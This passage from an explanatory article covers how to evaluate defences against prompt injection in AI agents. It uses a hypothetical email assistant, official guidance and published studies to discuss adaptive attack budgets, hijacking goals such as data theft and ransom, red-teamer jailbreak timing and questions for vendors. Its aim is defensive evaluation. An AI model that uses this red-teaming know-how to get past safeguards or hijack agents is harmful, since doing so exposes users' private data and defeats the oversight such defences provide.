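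### The cost to ordinary work

The tester gives Marvin 100 ordinary tasks with no attack present. Marvin completes 80 without the filter and 68 with it, a fall of 12 points. If the samples are independent, the confidence interval for that fall is about 0 to 24 points, so the loss is about as uncertain as the benefit. The owner had allowed for a fall of five points.

The owner also has to consider how often tasks fail and how often serious attacks happen. Losing 12 tasks in every 100 would be noticeable on the first day, while a serious attack might come once a year or never. But one stolen contract could do more harm than a year of failed tasks. The owner can't settle this from the success rates, because the answer depends on what is in the mailbox.

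### The claim that the results support

The tester can now write a much longer sentence than the vendor's:

> We tested 100 scenarios with an outsider who could place text in one email, practise on a copy of Marvin and make 200 queries per scenario. The filter reduced the share of scenarios in which private mail left the account from 60% to 45%, a difference of 15 percentage points (95% interval about 1 to 29, treating the samples as independent). The median number of queries before a success rose from 20 to 70. Marvin completed 68% of ordinary tasks with the filter and 80% without it.

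The report should also give the date, the versions of Marvin and the filter, the search method, the time people spent on the test, and the full table of results at each budget. A vendor who reported only one row of that table could choose a flattering budget. For example, the filter meets the owner's pass mark on security at 70 queries, where it cuts the number of broken scenarios from 51 to 23, but not at 200 queries.

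A single average can also hide differences between the attacker's goals. CAISI tested five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. It rose so little because some goals were much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because an attack that rarely succeeds can still matter if it would do great damage.

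Despite these results, an owner with a less sensitive mailbox, whose attackers give up after 20 queries, might reasonably accept the filter. Marvin's owner would do better to start with a rule that limits the addresses Marvin can send mail to.

### What official guidance covers

Government bodies in Britain and the United States have published guidance on evaluating safeguards. Most of it deals with users who misuse a model, so it applies better to jailbreaks than to attacks hidden in a stranger's email.

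| Guidance | Main threat | What it recommends | What is missing for a test like Marvin's |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, five-step process | Misuse by users | State the requirements, list the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular retests, then decide whether all this is sufficient | The institute's summary sets no attack budget and doesn't mention the cost to legitimate users |
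| NIST, draft on misuse | Misuse by users | Give a capable and independent red team a clear goal, test with and without safeguards, and record the team's access, time and results | The red-teaming advice doesn't cover utility, margins of error or success at different budgets |
| CAISI, tests of agent hijacking | Indirect prompt injection | Adapt attacks to the system, allow repeated attempts and report each goal separately | The tests don't compare an agent with and without an added defence, or measure utility |

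The AI Security Institute has the broadest view of what counts as a safeguard. It includes refusals and filters, measures that keep attackers out of a system, and measures that maintain the safeguards over time. It also encourages developers to have third parties collect or review the evidence. But it accepts static tests, automated attacks and human red-teaming as evidence, and its summary doesn't rank them, so a developer could follow all five steps and still rely too heavily on a static score.

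NIST is more specific about the attack itself. It recommends finding the lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds, from ordinary use of the product up to control of the weights. It also recommends that developers consider whether a way around the safeguards might become public before they can fix it. NIST asks them to weigh the costs and benefits of safeguards in general, but its draft doesn't make utility part of the red-team test.

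Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, go further in connecting a test to a decision. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer who wants to show that an AI assistant adds little risk of a large-scale attack by a novice with less than $30,000.

Each red-teamer tries to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests. The developer plots the time spent against the number of requests answered, with partial credit for partly useful replies. A second model then combines these curves with expert estimates of how long a novice would keep trying. The result is an estimate of how much the assistant adds to the existing risk.

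Clymer and colleagues also have a practical way to test account bans. The developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned but lets them continue, since a real ban would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. It then adds the time needed to get a new account, which a second team measures separately. A vendor who says monitoring makes up for a weak filter could test that claim the same way.

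The method needs several estimates that are hard to check, such as how many novices would give up after a given number of hours. It also assumes that the average red-teamer is more capable than the average novice attacker. Automated attack programs could weaken that assumption.

General guidance on AI testing fills only a few of the gaps. CAISI invited comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of practices for making results valid and repeatable. NIST has published statistical methods for measuring the uncertainty in language model scores, with results from 22 models on three tests of ability. Similar methods might help with attack tests, where repeated attempts at the same scenario aren't independent.

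NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming from its best-practice document. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. The taxonomy is meant to give later practice guides a common vocabulary. For now, a company that wants to test an injection filter has to combine advice from several documents.

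### An ordered scale of evidence

Most buyers can't run a test like the one on Marvin, but they can ask what kind of evidence lies behind a favourable result. This scale runs from the weakest to the strongest:

| Evidence | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The vendor's detection rate on a static attack set | The filter recognises texts on a list | The 99% in the invented case |
| 2. A static test of the whole system, with and without the defence | The effect on known attacks and on utility | Dhouib and colleagues' tests of RAISED |
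| 3. An adaptive test by the designers, with a stated budget | Some sign that the designers looked for weaknesses | Shi and colleagues' attacks on Progent's policy updates |
| 4. An adaptive test by outsiders whom the vendor pays | Attackers with different ideas and a reason to succeed | Anthropic's rewards for people who broke its classifiers |
| 5. An independent adaptive test with published code | A result that others can repeat and try to beat | Ma and colleagues' test of Progent |

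A second independent team with different methods would add more again, especially if it had full details of the defence.

How carefully a defence is tested can matter more than whether its designers or outsiders test it. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent independently, but their adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. For a system-level defence, the buyer should also read the rules to see which harmful actions they still allow.

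The scale applies only to results that favour a defence. A repeatable attack within the claim's threat model disproves the claim, even if a customer found it in an afternoon.

### Questions for a vendor

These questions are in rough order of importance. The first four would have exposed the problem with the invented filter.

1. What harmful outcome does the product prevent, and what can the attacker see and do? "Prompt injection" is too vague an answer.
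2. How many of the test attacks succeeded with the product switched off? If the vendor doesn't know, its detection rate may describe attacks that were harmless to begin with.
3. Who designed attacks against this version of the product, how many queries did they have, and what feedback did they get?
4. How did success change as the attackers made more attempts? The vendor should have a curve or a table, with results for each scenario.
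5. How many ordinary tasks does a system like ours complete with and without the product? The test should use the buyer's model, because the same filter can cost much more utility on one model than on another.
6. What has changed since the test? A new model, a new tool or an update to the filter can make the old result irrelevant.
7. What happens when somebody reports a way around the product? Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that British officials see rewards for such reports as a possible way to keep safeguards effective after release. According to Professional Security, they have suggested principles for running these schemes. A vendor should be able to give the typical time from a report to a fix.
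8. May we attack the product ourselves, or hire somebody to do it, and publish the results?

Answering the last question may require a change to the contract. Software terms can forbid the probing that a red team has to do, and NIST recommends that developers consider waiving their terms of service and legal liability for testers. A buyer has the most influence over those terms before signing.
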